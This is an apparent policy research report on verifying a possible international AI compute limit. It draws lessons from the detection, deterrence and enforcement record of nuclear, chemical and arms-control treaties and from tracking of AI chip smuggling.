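Baker compared treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons, treaties limiting the American and Russian arsenals, and bans on nuclear tests, and found no known major failure in the strongest widely used verification system for each. For treaties against the spread of weapons, that system is ordinary IAEA safeguards combined with the Additional Protocol. For arsenal limits, it is the mutual inspections under the 1987 missile treaty and the later START I and New START treaties. For test bans, it is the International Monitoring System, a network of about 300 stations that record tremors and sound waves and sample the air for radioactive particles.

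Under the IAEA's older safeguards, inspectors missed the undeclared plants in Iraq, Iran, Libya and Syria, weapons research in Yugoslavia, and suspicious purchases by South Korea. But Baker found no attempt in about fifty years to divert a bomb's worth of material from a plant under those safeguards. This may be because inspections made declared plants a poor place to cheat, so states built undeclared ones when they wanted a bomb.

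Few states have tried to evade the stronger verification systems. Baker found no state that had tried to build a secret enrichment or reprocessing plant while applying the Additional Protocol. Under the treaties on arsenals, the only accusation of serious secret cheating came 26 years after the 1987 treaty took effect, when the United States said that Russia had developed and flight-tested a banned missile. The monitoring stations detected all six North Korean nuclear tests, but North Korea announced those tests itself.

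Detecting every violation in such a small sample is only weak evidence of a high detection rate. If a system detects each violation with probability d, it catches all n violations with probability d^n. A system that detected only 37% of violations would still have a 5% chance of catching three out of three. A lack of findings also doesn't always mean that inspectors have ruled out cheating. For 2021, the IAEA was still evaluating whether 60 of the 132 states with a protocol in force had undeclared nuclear material or activities.

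### Surveys of other agreements

Wasil and colleagues describe one case of non-compliance under each of five security agreements. Only two, Soviet biological weapons and Iranian enrichment, were secret programmes, and neither discovery began with a treaty body. The other three involved more open defiance. Syria used chemical weapons and failed to comply with inspections, Russia stopped inspections under New START, and critics accuse Russia of blocking updates to a shared list of export controls. Because the survey covers one chosen example per agreement, it can't show how often states cheat or how often they get caught.

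*How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) compares types of inspection using a database of 99 verification mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015, compiled by the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University. In bilateral treaties the two sides inspect each other 95% of the time, while multilateral treaties use international inspectors about half the time. International inspectors use remote monitoring, such as permanent cameras, eight or nine times as often as states that inspect each other. All seven clauses that forbid hiding things from the other side's satellites and sensors are in bilateral treaties, so a multilateral compute treaty with such a clause would have no precedent in the database.

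The database covers what treaties allowed, not what inspectors found, so it gives no detection rate either. Andersson Sundén and colleagues report that states tend not to request challenge inspections when the suspected violator is backed by a great power, which is one reason detection can fail. They would therefore let unusual readings from compute monitoring trigger an inspection automatically, without any government having to make an accusation.

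### The record of intelligence services

Intelligence services supplied the first lead in many of the nuclear cases, so the odds of detection depend partly on how good those services are. The National Research Council's *Monitoring Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials* (2005) rates the American record as good, concluding that in every known case American intelligence discovered the weapons programme well before it produced a bomb. Analysts had identified the main Soviet plants by 1948, a year before the first Soviet test, and all of China's major plants before they began operating.

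They were worse at judging progress. Two years before China's first nuclear test, they thought the plant that would enrich its uranium was three years from operating. India's 1974 test surprised them, although they knew about the facilities behind it.

The council's standard is generous because it measures detection against the completion of a bomb, not the start of the programme. Israel's reactor at Dimona, which broke no treaty, counts as an early detection under this standard. The Wilson Center's *Desert Mystery* quotes two historians who call it an intelligence breakdown. The United States recognised what Israel was building only in late 1960, more than five years after Israel secretly decided to begin and at least two years after digging started. The council also counts Iraq as a success, although its calutrons went undetected until after the Gulf War.

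The council judges that a secret programme to produce new weapons material would very likely be detected early, but that doubts about hidden stocks of old material could last for many years, perhaps decades. Both judgements assume that states make detailed declarations and admit inspectors. *Environmental Detection of Clandestine Nuclear Weapon Programs* gives a reason for caution about the judgement on production. It found that nobody had yet deployed a robust system for sensing secret nuclear work in the environment, partly because of high costs and simple countermeasures.

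Alex Bollfrass, a political scientist, used declassified archives to compare Cold War estimates of foreign nuclear programmes by American, British and German intelligence. He reports in Good Authority that American and British estimates were right well over 90% of the time, and continental European ones only half the time. Since the 1960s, underestimates had been ten times as common as overestimates. Analysts made more mistakes about large programmes and those that relied heavily on imports. Their estimates tended to be better where IAEA inspections were stricter, even if the inspectors only checked the accounts of declared plants.

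The 90% figure includes correct judgements about countries with nothing to hide, so it is not the chance of finding a secret programme. The errors about large programmes are a bad sign for a compute limit between the United States and China, which have the world's largest AI industries. The effect of inspections is more encouraging, since inspectors might help analysts find a hidden data centre even if they never found one themselves.

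### How long the violations lasted

The table lists the main violations from the case histories. A violation counts as exposed once other governments or the public had firm evidence of it.

| Violation | Start | Exposure | Lag in years | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet whaling | 1948 | 1993 | 45 | Insiders with secret records |
| Iranian centrifuges | Mid-1980s | 2002 | About 17 | An opposition group, with American intelligence already watching the site |
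| Unreported southern bluefin tuna | About 1990 | 2006 | About 16 | Market sales that exceeded reported catches |
| Soviet biological weapons | 1975 | 1989 | About 14 | A defector |
| Iraqi uranium enrichment | About 1982 | 1991 | About 9 | Inspections after a lost war, guided by intelligence |
| Libyan centrifuges | 1997 | 2003 | About 6 | Spies among the suppliers and a search of a ship |
| Syrian reactor | About 2001 | 2007 | About 6 | Israeli intelligence |
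| CFC-11 production | 2012–2013 | 2018 | 5–6 | Measurements of the air |
| Iraqi concealment of biological weapons work | 1991 | 1995 | About 4 | Suppliers' records, then a defection |
| South Korean laser enrichment | 2000 | 2004 | About 4 | South Korea's own disclosure |
| North Korean plutonium | 1989 | 1992 | About 3 | Swipe samples |
| Iranian plant at Fordow | 2007 or earlier | 2009 | 2 or more | Western intelligence |

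The median lag before cheating was found is six years. The average is about eleven years, pulled up by Soviet whaling. Inspectors' own work was the main cause of exposure in only two cases, North Korea's plutonium and Iraq's biological weapons.

Most of these lags could reasonably be a year or more longer or shorter, and a few are much less certain. Iran's lag falls from 17 years to about 11 if it starts with the first clear violation, the unreported import of Chinese uranium in 1991. The date of exposure also depends on who needed to know and how much proof they needed. The lag for the Soviet biological programme is 14 years if it ends when a defector described the programme to British officials, but 17 if it ends when a Russian president admitted it. Western analysts already had grounds for suspicion in 1979, after the deaths at Sverdlovsk. In Syria's case, the IAEA received the evidence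 months after Israel had bombed the reactor.

### A yearly chance of detection

In a simple model of detection lags, a hidden violation has the same chance, p, of being discovered each year. The chance that it stays hidden for n years is then (1 − p)^n. If p is 0.15, about 44% of violations would still be hidden after five years and about 20% after ten.

In this model the average lag is 1/p, so a p of 0.15 means an average lag of six to seven years. The table's average of eleven years implies a p of about 0.09, or about 0.13 without Soviet whaling. Twelve cases this different can give only a rough estimate of p.

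A constant p is also unrealistic, because concealment and detection both change over time. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, model a race between the two. Tools that help a state build a bomb in secret improve smoothly, because companies develop them for other reasons. Detection improves in jumps, usually after a scandal such as the discovery of Iraq's programme. If recent trends continue, the model gives a 16% chance that at least one secret weapons attempt worldwide goes undetected over ten years. The chance rises to 33% if AI speeds up the tools for proliferation as fast as Allison and Herzog think plausible.

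Those results depend on a questionable assumed detection rate. Allison and Herzog set the model's rate to match the IAEA's goal of a 90% chance of detecting a significant diversion of nuclear material, but they apply it to undeclared enrichment, which the agency's inspectors were much worse at finding.

How high p needs to be depends on how long the cheating takes. At a yearly p of 0.15, the chance of exposure in any one month is only 1.3%, so a state that needed one month of computing would almost certainly finish, unless the site's construction had already exposed it. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks the greater danger would develop much more slowly. It estimates that the United States and China could trace 98.5% of existing chips, and that a state would need more than ten years to gain a decisive advantage from the rest, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan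 A* (2026). Over ten years, a p of 0.15 gives an 80% chance of exposure.

### Why several methods catch less than expected

Inspectors would use more than one method. If the methods succeed or fail independently, with yearly chances p₁, p₂ and so on of detecting a violation, the chance that at least one succeeds in a given year is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)… Three methods that each have a 10% chance would together have a 27% chance. With all three, 21% of violations would stay hidden for five years, compared with 59% with only one.

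That calculation overstates the chance of detection because a state that is careful about one method is usually careful about the others. Suppose that half of all cheating states are careless and half are careful, and that each method has an 18% chance per year of catching a careless state but only a 2% chance of catching a careful one. The average is still 10%, but 39% of violations now go undetected for five years instead of 21%. In that time, the three methods together catch 95% of the careless states and only 26% of the careful ones.

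Leaks raise the same difficulty, because staff in a secret programme may not decide independently whether to talk. The National Research Council points out that one defector among several hundred staff could be enough to expose a secret production programme. If each of 300 people independently had a 0.1% chance of talking in a given year, the chance of a leak that year would be 26%. With 10,000 people, a leak would be almost certain. Yet the Soviet biological programme employed thousands of people and went fourteen years without a defector like Pasechnik. The same security service watched all of them, so their decisions were not independent.

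Other methods work only in sequence. Inspectors could take samples at the Syrian site only after governments had told them where to look and Syria had let them in. If there is a 30% chance of a tip, a 50% chance that the state then admits inspectors and an 80% chance that samples then prove the violation, the overall chance of proof is 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 12%. Better laboratory equipment could raise that to 15% at most.

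Methods can also strengthen each other, as supply records and a defection did in Iraq, so the true result may be higher or lower than a simple estimate. Koopmanschap and Barten say that public information gives little basis for estimating how well intelligence agencies could find hidden data centres by combining methods. They think that a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult to hide, but that nobody could rule one out with full confidence.

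### Violations missing from the list

Every list of violations leaves out the ones that nobody has found. In the example above, the careless half of the cheats would account for 78% of the violations exposed within five years. Anyone who studied only the exposed cases would think cheats were clumsier than they are, and would set p too high.

The dates in the table are also misleading, because recent violations could be included only if they were found quickly. The six violations that began before 1991 went undetected for 17 years on average, compared with less than five for the six that began later. A violation that began in 2005 and will be discovered in 2035 can't be in the table yet. Detection may well have improved too, since inspectors gained environmental sampling and commercial satellite images in the 1990s.

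Chip smuggling gives some idea of how much can go undetected. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) found evidence in indictments and news investigations for nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China by the end of 2025. Its median estimate of the true total is 660,000, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. On the median estimate, investigators and journalists had documented less than half of the smuggled chips.

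Undiscovered cases also affect Allison and Herzog's model. They support their estimate of how often states attempt secret nuclear programmes by counting the four discovered between 1991 and 2024, or about 0.11 a year. This is a worldwide rate of discovery, not the chance of exposing any one programme. If only half of all programmes were ever discovered, the true rate of attempts would be twice as high.

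Baker gives two reasons to think that few nuclear secrets remain. A bomb brings deterrence and prestige only if others know about it, and new leaders often reveal what their predecessors hid. The first reason is weaker for AI, because a state could use a forbidden model for hacking or weapons design without telling anyone. The second still applies, but such revelations come slowly. When a government falls, its archives may open whether or not outsiders suspected it of cheating, so fallen governments are a fairer sample than governments that were caught. The Soviet archives revealed far more illegal whaling than other countries had been able to establish. In Iraq after 2003, searchers found far less evidence of banned weapons than the American government had expected.

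### False alarms

On 16 August 1997, seismic stations recorded a small tremor near Novaya Zemlya, the Arctic islands where Russia has its nuclear test site. Russia had signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty the year before, and American officials suspected a secret test, partly because satellites had shown activity at the site. Seismologists then placed the tremor under the Kara Sea, about 130 km away, and that November the CIA accepted that it had not been a nuclear explosion. The satellite and seismic evidence had seemed to confirm each other by coincidence. Scientists outside government could correct the mistake because they had access to readings from several countries.

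Resolving a suspicion about a site requires access to it. In August 1998, American newspapers reported that intelligence analysts suspected North Korea of hiding a nuclear plant in a huge underground complex at Kumchang-ri. North Korea at first demanded $300 million for a visit. It admitted an American team in May 1999, after months of negotiation and new promises of food aid. The team found a network of mostly empty tunnels, and the State Department concluded that they held no reactor or reprocessing plant and were poorly suited to either. The visit couldn't show what North Korea had planned to put there.

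The false alarm that did the most harm was over Iraq in 2003. Bollfrass calls it a major exception to the usual pattern of underestimating foreign programmes. Inspectors had returned to Iraq in November 2002, and on 7 March 2003 the head of the IAEA told the Security Council that they had found no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons programme. The invasion began less than two weeks later. Part of the American case for war came from an Iraqi defector, code-named Curveball, who had described mobile biological weapons laboratories and later admitted to inventing them. Other defectors exposed real programmes in the Soviet Union and Iraq, but an inspectorate that rewards informants will also receive false reports.

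A more sensitive search usually produces more false alarms. The National Research Council describes a design for 26 air-sampling stations in the Middle East that allowed a 5% false-alarm rate. With one reading a week, that would mean two or three false alarms a year even if no country had a secret plant.

The problem gets worse when inspectors have to check many sites to find one violation. Suppose a country has 2,000 large industrial buildings, one of which contains a hidden data centre. A method that flags a real data centre 90% of the time and any other building 1% of the time would flag about twenty buildings by mistake. Each alarm would have only about a 4% chance of being right.

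If inspectors acted only when two such methods agreed, and the methods made independent mistakes, about 80% of alarms would be correct, but the chance of flagging the real site would fall from 90% to 81%. The mistakes may not be independent, however. An aluminium smelter uses a lot of electricity and gives off a lot of heat, so it could be mistaken for the real site in both electricity records and thermal images.

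## Whether detection deters, and the violations that were detected and tolerated

A government that expects to get caught may still cheat if it expects few consequences. In several well-documented cases, the other parties knew about a violation for years while it continued, so better inspection would have changed little.

### When cheating pays

Suppose a state gains G from an undetected violation and loses C from a detected one, both relative to complying. If the chance of detection is p, violating yields (1 − p)G − pC on average, so complying is the better choice once p exceeds G/(G + C). Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, derives an equivalent condition for arms-control inspections.

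If a violator gains 1 by escaping detection and loses 4 by being caught, a detection chance above 20% is enough to deter. If the loss is only 0.25, the chance has to exceed 80%. Avenhaus applies similar reasoning to ticket inspectors in Munich. If the fine is twenty times the fare, checking one passenger in twenty makes dodging the fare cost as much on average as paying it.

This simple version assumes that a state loses its gain when it gets caught. That fits a half-built reactor, which an enemy can bomb, better than a trained AI model, which its owner can copy before anyone arrives. If the state keeps its gain G and suffers a penalty P when caught, it is deterred only when the probability of detection p exceeds G/P. A penalty four times the gain then requires a detection chance above 25%, and if the penalty is smaller than the gain, even certain detection won't deter.

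False accusations also weaken deterrence, because they make compliance less rewarding. In Avenhaus's model, if a complying state has a chance a of a false alarm that causes it a loss F, the detection chance needed to deter cheating rises to (G + aF)/(G + C). For a gain G of 1 and a loss C of 4, a 25% chance of a false alarm with a loss of 2 raises the needed detection chance from 20% to 30%. Inspectors therefore can't strengthen deterrence indefinitely by acting on weaker evidence.

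Lippitz and Strait (1989) reach the same conclusion in *Deterrence of Arms Control Treaty Evasion by Suspect Site Inspections*. They worked at Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, and wrote when the United States expected the Soviet Union to obstruct any inspection that might find a violation. They argue that inspections could deter cheating even so, partly by reducing what a state gains from it. For example, a state that has to be ready to clear a site at short notice must spend more to hide the same weapons.

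### Iklé's question

The American strategist Fred Iklé thought that arms-control debates paid too much attention to the probability of detection (p) and too little to its consequences (C). *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (Iklé 1960) argued that the risk of detection deters a state only if it expects the consequences to outweigh its gains. Iklé put the point as a question in the title of his January 1961 *Foreign Affairs* article, "After Detection—What?"

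*Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts, 2001) sets out the answers in Iklé's article. Iklé expected world opinion to forget violations quickly. He thought the injured government might also hesitate to respond if it valued other long-term policies more, and that economic and political sanctions were unlikely to work without military measures behind them.

Iklé divided those military measures into two kinds. Restorative measures return the injured state to the position it would have held without the agreement, for example by building the weapons it had given up. They deter poorly because the cheat gains if undetected and is no worse off if caught. C is then close to zero, so deterrence requires a detection chance close to 100%. Punitive measures leave the cheat worse off than before, but the injured state has to pay for more arms and risk a faster arms race.

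Governments have since acquired more ways to respond, including specialised treaty bodies and sanctions through the UN Security Council. But Roberts points out that violating a multilateral treaty may threaten only a few of its members. Middle Eastern governments took little interest in North Korea's nuclear violations, and East Asian governments took little interest in Iraq's. Governments that want to avoid imposing penalties may also find it easier to dispute the evidence. The "yellow rain" accusations of the 1980s gave American allies a reason to dispute it for years.

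### German rearmament under the Versailles treaty

The Treaty of Versailles, imposed on Germany in 1919 after the First World War, limited the German army to 100,000 men and banned tanks, military aircraft and submarines. It let Allied inspectors go anywhere in Germany as often as they wished. *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* (Koch, Scheber and Guthe, 2018) explains why these powers achieved less than the Allies hoped. There were too few inspectors, and they had to work through German liaison officers, who obstructed them and almost always warned sites of surprise visits. For most of 1923, Germany stopped nearly all inspections in protest at the French and Belgian occupation of the Ruhr, its main industrial region.

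Much of the work moved abroad. The arms maker Krupp developed guns and tanks in Sweden and the Netherlands. This was arguably legal, because the treaty restricted arms production in Germany and trade across its borders but did not stop German firms from making weapons elsewhere. German shipbuilders set up Ingenieurskantoor voor Scheepsbouw, a company in The Hague that sold submarine designs to other navies. German crews gained experience by testing the finished boats at sea. A compute agreement would have the same loophole if it covered data centres on a state's territory but not those its companies rented in other countries.

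The German army also made a secret arrangement with the Soviet Union and used a front company, GEFU, to finance factories there. Almost 1,000 German pilots, mechanics and engineers trained at an air base in Lipetsk, and the two armies tested tanks together at Kazan. In Germany, Krupp's designers worked under a false name on tanks they called light, medium and heavy tractors. After 1926 the new state airline, Lufthansa, provided cover for training military pilots.

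The Allies missed some of this, including the "tractors", but they knew about many other violations. In December 1924 their inspectors reported that Germany had rebuilt its banned General Staff, was training volunteers, and had kept too much military equipment. Britain and France still signed the Locarno security pact with Germany ten months later and withdrew their troops from the northern Rhineland soon afterwards.

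On 3 December 1926 the *Manchester Guardian* revealed something the inspectors had missed, the German army's dealings with the Soviet Union. Nine days later the Allies agreed to withdraw their inspectors from Germany by the end of January. On 16 December Philipp Scheidemann, a former head of government, described the violations at length in the German parliament. The cabinet lost a confidence vote the next day, but the Allies kept to their timetable. According to Koch and colleagues, the Allies had already known about everything except the Soviet connection.

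Germany did respond to credible threats. In 1920, when Britain and France threatened to occupy more territory, it quickly met most of their demands on disarmament. It gave way to another threat in 1921. Inspection was much the same before and after these threats, so the change in behaviour is better explained by a higher C than by a higher p. Britain and France couldn't keep up the pressure because they wanted different things. France feared another invasion, while Britain cared more about a stable Germany and increasingly thought the treaty unfair.

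The League of Nations, which took over responsibility for investigating violations in 1927, did nothing. Krupp moved its secret design office back to its main works in Essen. When Hitler openly rejected the limits in March 1935, the Allies objected but took no action, and three months later Britain signed an agreement that let Germany build a navy 35% as large as its own. By then Britain and France were overestimating German strength. The violations they had tolerated in the 1920s helped make these overestimates believable, and the overestimates made enforcement look more dangerous than it was.

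### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited American and Soviet defences against nuclear missiles. It allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country, facing outwards, since a radar deep inside the country could also help guide interceptors. In July 1983 American satellites found the Soviet Union building an enormous radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, about 750 km from the nearest border and facing north-east across Soviet territory.

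The Americans who negotiated the treaty had thought such a violation very unlikely, because a radar that size would be almost impossible to hide. Koch and colleagues conclude that the Soviet leadership built it anyway because it expected the American response to be tolerable. In the inequality's terms, p was close to one, but the leadership expected C to be small.

Soviet officials said the radar was for tracking satellites, which the treaty allowed. They let American congressmen visit the unfinished site in 1987, but the visit did not settle the dispute. A state that built a huge data centre in plain view could similarly say it was only for serving customers.

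The violation also competed for attention with arguments about other treaties. In an article that White House staff passed to President Reagan in October 1983, the Republican senator Malcolm Wallop complained that quibbling over the technical and legal details of Soviet violations was distracting from the state of American military power.

The Reagan and Bush administrations insisted for more than six years that the Soviet Union dismantle the radar, and from 1988 they made this a condition for concluding a new treaty on long-range nuclear weapons. In October 1989 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told parliament that the radar was an open violation and that the government would take it down.

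The radar case is the only one of the four Koch and colleagues studied in which the violator returned to compliance peacefully. They credit American persistence but doubt that it would have worked so well without Gorbachev, who wanted better relations with the West. They also think that America's allies, who doubted that the radar mattered much, would have weakened the demand if they had been parties to the treaty. Similarly, if only two or three members of a large compute agreement felt threatened by a violation, the others might prefer to overlook it.

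### Russia's 9M729 missile

The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the United States and the Soviet Union from having ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. Inspections under the treaty ended in 2001, after both sides had destroyed the banned missiles. In July 2014 the American government publicly accused Russia of testing a new ground-launched cruise missile, which it later identified as the 9M729.

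Dan Coats, then the US director of national intelligence, explained in 2018 how Russia had disguised the tests. The treaty allowed tests beyond 500 km from a fixed launcher if the missile was meant for ships or aircraft. Russia first flew the 9M729 well beyond 500 km from a fixed launcher, then flew it less than 500 km from a mobile launcher. Each test looked permissible by itself, but together they allowed Russia to develop a banned weapon. Russia denied this and said the missile's range was 480 km.

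American intelligence found the missile without inspectors, although inspections might have helped find it sooner or prove the case. The accusation did not stop Russia, which had deployed several battalions of the missile by late 2018. The Obama administration responded mainly with diplomacy. The Trump administration added trade restrictions on two Russian companies in 2017 and left the treaty in August 2019. For several years the United States withheld much of its evidence to protect its sources, and NATO did not formally endorse the finding until December 2018.

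Leaving the treaty was a restorative measure in Iklé's sense. It freed the United States to build similar missiles, but also freed Russia to keep the 9M729. Vladimir Putin had said in 2007 that the treaty no longer served Russia's interests, so its collapse may not have punished Russia much. In October 2025 Ukraine's foreign minister confirmed that Russia had used the missile against Ukraine, and another senior Ukrainian official said Russia had launched it 23 times since August.

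### Syria's chemical weapons declaration

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus brought it close to war with the United States. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which other countries helped to remove and destroy. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out inspections under the convention, sent a team in 2014 to check whether the declaration was complete.

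The team found traces of undeclared nerve agents and other signs that Syria's declaration left out material and activities. Syria amended the declaration repeatedly, but 19 of the 26 issues the team raised were still unresolved when Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024. The inspectors had established that the declaration was incomplete, but they could not find out everything it omitted without Syria's cooperation.

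Other investigators found that Assad's forces had used sarin and chlorine after Syria joined the convention. In 2017 Russia vetoed an extension of the joint UN and OPCW investigation that had attributed several attacks to Syrian forces. The United States bombed Syrian military targets that year, and again in 2018 with Britain and France. Both raids were responses to the use of chemical weapons, and they left the gaps in Syria's declaration unresolved. In 2021 the convention's members suspended Syria's voting rights, a mild penalty for a government fighting for survival.

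Syria's new government invited the OPCW back, and OPCW inspectors began visiting suspected sites in 2025. The organisation said there might be more than 100 sites to examine, far more than Assad's government had declared. So outsiders had missed part of the programme and failed to act on the part they had detected, and neither problem eased much until the government changed.

### Whether anyone would enforce a compute limit

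Dodge and Hochberg (2026) make these precedents central to their case against a treaty in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*. They argue that the United States would obey an AI agreement because its courts would enforce it, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies did not comply. They add that China, which is behind in leading models and chips, would gain from slowing the United States even if it complied, and would gain more by cheating.

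They also think AI is a poor subject for arms control. A missile is recognisably a weapon, but the same model can write a legal brief, plan a fraud and help to design a protein without any change that an inspector could see. They would have the United States develop AI as fast as possible and, with its allies, deny China chips, chipmaking tools and cloud access. (They disclose that the AI model Claude largely wrote their section on the current state of AI, which contains much of this argument.)

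In terms of the inequality, their argument is that if an AI lead could bring lasting military dominance, the gain, G, may be far larger than any penalty other states would impose. With a gain of 100 and a loss of 4, inspectors would need a detection chance above 96% to deter cheating. For a 20% chance to be enough, the loss would have to rise to 400.

History supports part of Dodge and Hochberg's case. Britain and France did tolerate German violations that they knew about, but partly because their governments disagreed about the danger. Krasnoyarsk shows that a determined government can sometimes get a violation reversed. Dodge and Hochberg's alternative also depends on tracking hardware. They say that computing time doesn't lend itself to inspection, yet they want strict controls on physical chips, cloud access and even chips that buyers already have. They admit that restricted chips get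 past existing controls, citing men charged in Singapore with misrepresenting where servers containing such chips would go. If the United States could prevent this, some of the same methods would help to verify a treaty.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose draft treaty has the strictest thresholds, replies that leaders would behave differently if they believed that superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) would probably kill everyone. They would accept intrusive inspections and spend billions of dollars improving them. They would start with diplomacy and sanctions against a violator but would be willing to destroy its data centres. MIRI calls this "verification at gunpoint".

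A shared fear of extinction would raise the penalty for cheating and make the gain shrink or disappear, since a leader who expected the forbidden system to kill everyone would have little reason to build it. Deterrence is harder when a leader thinks that the danger is exaggerated, or that other countries' projects are dangerous but their own is safe. That leader would see a large gain from cheating, and only the threat of force would deter them.

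MIRI's proposal needs strong enforcement because MIRI expects some chips to escape monitoring. One of its researchers guesses that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would remain unmonitored, though the number should fall as chips wear out. If a state could gather 10,000 of them in one place, it could reach MIRI's proposed limit of 10^24 FLOP in about three days, or in less than an hour and a half with 500,000. At that limit, even 10,000 unmonitored chips is a serious gap, although MIRI hopes the number would be low enough not to be a major concern.

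Threats of force are also much more credible against some states than others. The United States and Israel bombed Iranian nuclear sites in 2025, when Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, but no American president attacked the radar at Krasnoyarsk, in the nuclear-armed Soviet Union. An attack on a Chinese or American data centre could start a nuclear war, so a government might doubt that its rivals would attack on ambiguous evidence. Koch and colleagues found that the threat of military action was the most effective inducement in three of their four cases, but judged the 1998 American and British air strikes on Iraq counterproductive.

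### Inspections and military secrets

If governments can't count on heavy penalties, they can try to raise the chance of detection, usually by giving inspectors more access. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that the need for such access is a large part of why arms control is so rare. Access good enough to reassure a rival can also show it where to strike in a later war, so a state may reject an agreement it would be willing to obey.

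In January 1999, shortly after the air strikes, American officials acknowledged that US intelligence had used the UN inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi government. Iraq had its own reasons to obstruct the inspectors, but its long-standing accusation that they were spying turned out to be partly true.

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) applies Coe and Vaynman's argument to a hypothetical agreement under which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance. To check the declarations, inspectors might need to know how many chips a site has, how they are connected and how busy they are. That information could reveal how quickly a country could mobilise its computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do military work. Later AI tools could extract more from the same records, so a state would also have to worry about what its rival might infer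 in ten years. Inspecting missile silos carries less of this risk because they are separate from civilian industry.

Daley's main historical example is the attempt to ban all nuclear tests. In early 1963 Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year, while the United States wanted seven. Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so some visits were necessary, but the Soviet government feared that visitors would spy. Daley points out that both numbers reflected political judgements about how much uncertainty a government should accept, rather than scientific findings.

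The number of inspections needed to deter a secret test depends heavily on the penalty the country expects, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose that a country has 20 ambiguous tremors a year, one of them caused by a secret test, and that inspectors choose k of them at random and always recognise a test. The chance of detection is then k/20. If the gain from an undetected test is 1 and the loss from getting caught is 4, deterrence requires more than four inspections, so three would be too few and seven would be enough. If the loss is only 1, deterrence requires more than ten, so even seven would be too few.

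The two governments also disagreed about inspection procedures and the treaty's wording. In August 1963 they settled for a treaty with Britain that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which they could detect without visiting each other's territory. It left underground tests unrestricted.

Critics of a complete ban had also warned that a state could muffle a nuclear test by setting it off in a large underground cavity. This was possible, but how much it mattered depended on uncertain assumptions about geology, construction and the other evidence such a test would leave. Opponents of the ban chose the assumptions most favourable to cheating, while supporters stressed how hard it would be to hide a test this way. Daley expects similar arguments about splitting a training run across several sites or using more efficient algorithms to stay under a compute limit.

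Daley describes a loop in which fear of spying leads a state to restrict access, which leaves its rival less certain that it is complying. The rival's domestic critics then demand stricter checks, which increase the fear of spying. Daley suggests building safeguards that let the inspected state see exactly what information leaves its sites, and jointly testing proposed methods of evasion before negotiating positions harden. The parties should also agree in advance what counts as a serious breach and how they will respond, perhaps with extra inspections or a loss of market access. The response would have to come before anyone could copy the model.

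Even these measures would leave some doubt. In *Trust, but P(verify)*, Panda and McKeon (2026) warn AI researchers against designing verification around the worst case. Both have worked on nuclear weapons policy, and they say politics has obstructed nuclear verification more than technology has. They recognise that governments find it hard to ignore worst cases when a technology could do enormous harm, as American planners never stopped fearing a Soviet first strike. But uncertainty about a rival also does harm when there is no agreement. After failing to agree on inspections in 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union carried out more than a thousand further nuclear tests underground.

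## How well AI chips and data centres can be found today

Smugglers already get AI chips past American export controls, and researchers search for large data centres from the outside. Both offer evidence about how inspectors might fare under a compute limit, but neither tests a treaty. China never agreed to the export controls, and few of the data centres that researchers have mapped were secret.

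### Following chips from the factory

Tracking production is plausible because TSMC, three memory makers and ASML dominate the supply of AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a system in which inspectors would register every new AI chip at the factory and follow it through testing and packaging until it was installed in a monitored data centre. Governments would by default refuse to let chips or chipmaking equipment leave the monitored system, and any factory that inspectors could not track would have to stop production.

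Counting chips at the factory is hard because many come out faulty. A standard silicon wafer has room for about 60 of the largest processors, so a plant that processes 10,000 wafers a month makes about 600,000 processors. If it reports that 40% of them work when 42% do, it can list 12,000 good chips as scrap every month. That many H100s could reach a limit of 10^24 FLOP in less than three days. Inspectors would therefore have to test the rejects or watch staff destroy them. They could also compare the plant's output with another company's sales of the specialised memory that AI processors need.

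According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the Chinese technology company Huawei allegedly obtained more than two million chips from TSMC through front companies. If so, TSMC could have counted every chip correctly and still recorded the wrong buyer.

Inspectors who watched only TSMC would also miss chips made in China's own factories. SMIC, the country's largest chip manufacturer, makes AI processors that Huawei designs. By 2025, these chips had made little difference to China's leading models. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) found that developers had used Chinese chips to train only two of 22 notable models made exclusively in China. In November 2026, Scott Bessent still thought Chinese supply was years behind. But as that supply grows, tracking foreign chips will cover a shrinking share of the chips China uses.

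How much this weakens production tracking depends on whether China takes part. Foreign inspectors have no access to Chinese plants under export controls, but they would under a treaty that included China, and those plants would add only a few large sites to monitor. Secret factories are a more distant problem. Koopmanschap and Barten expect them to become feasible if the compute needed for a violation falls far enough for simpler plants to supply the chips. They add that such a plant would still be easier to find than the data centre it supplied. Theft in transit also becomes easier as the number of chips required falls.

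### How many chips smugglers have moved to China

The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. Epoch AI's median estimate is that chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, which would be about a third of China's AI computing power and 3% of the world's.

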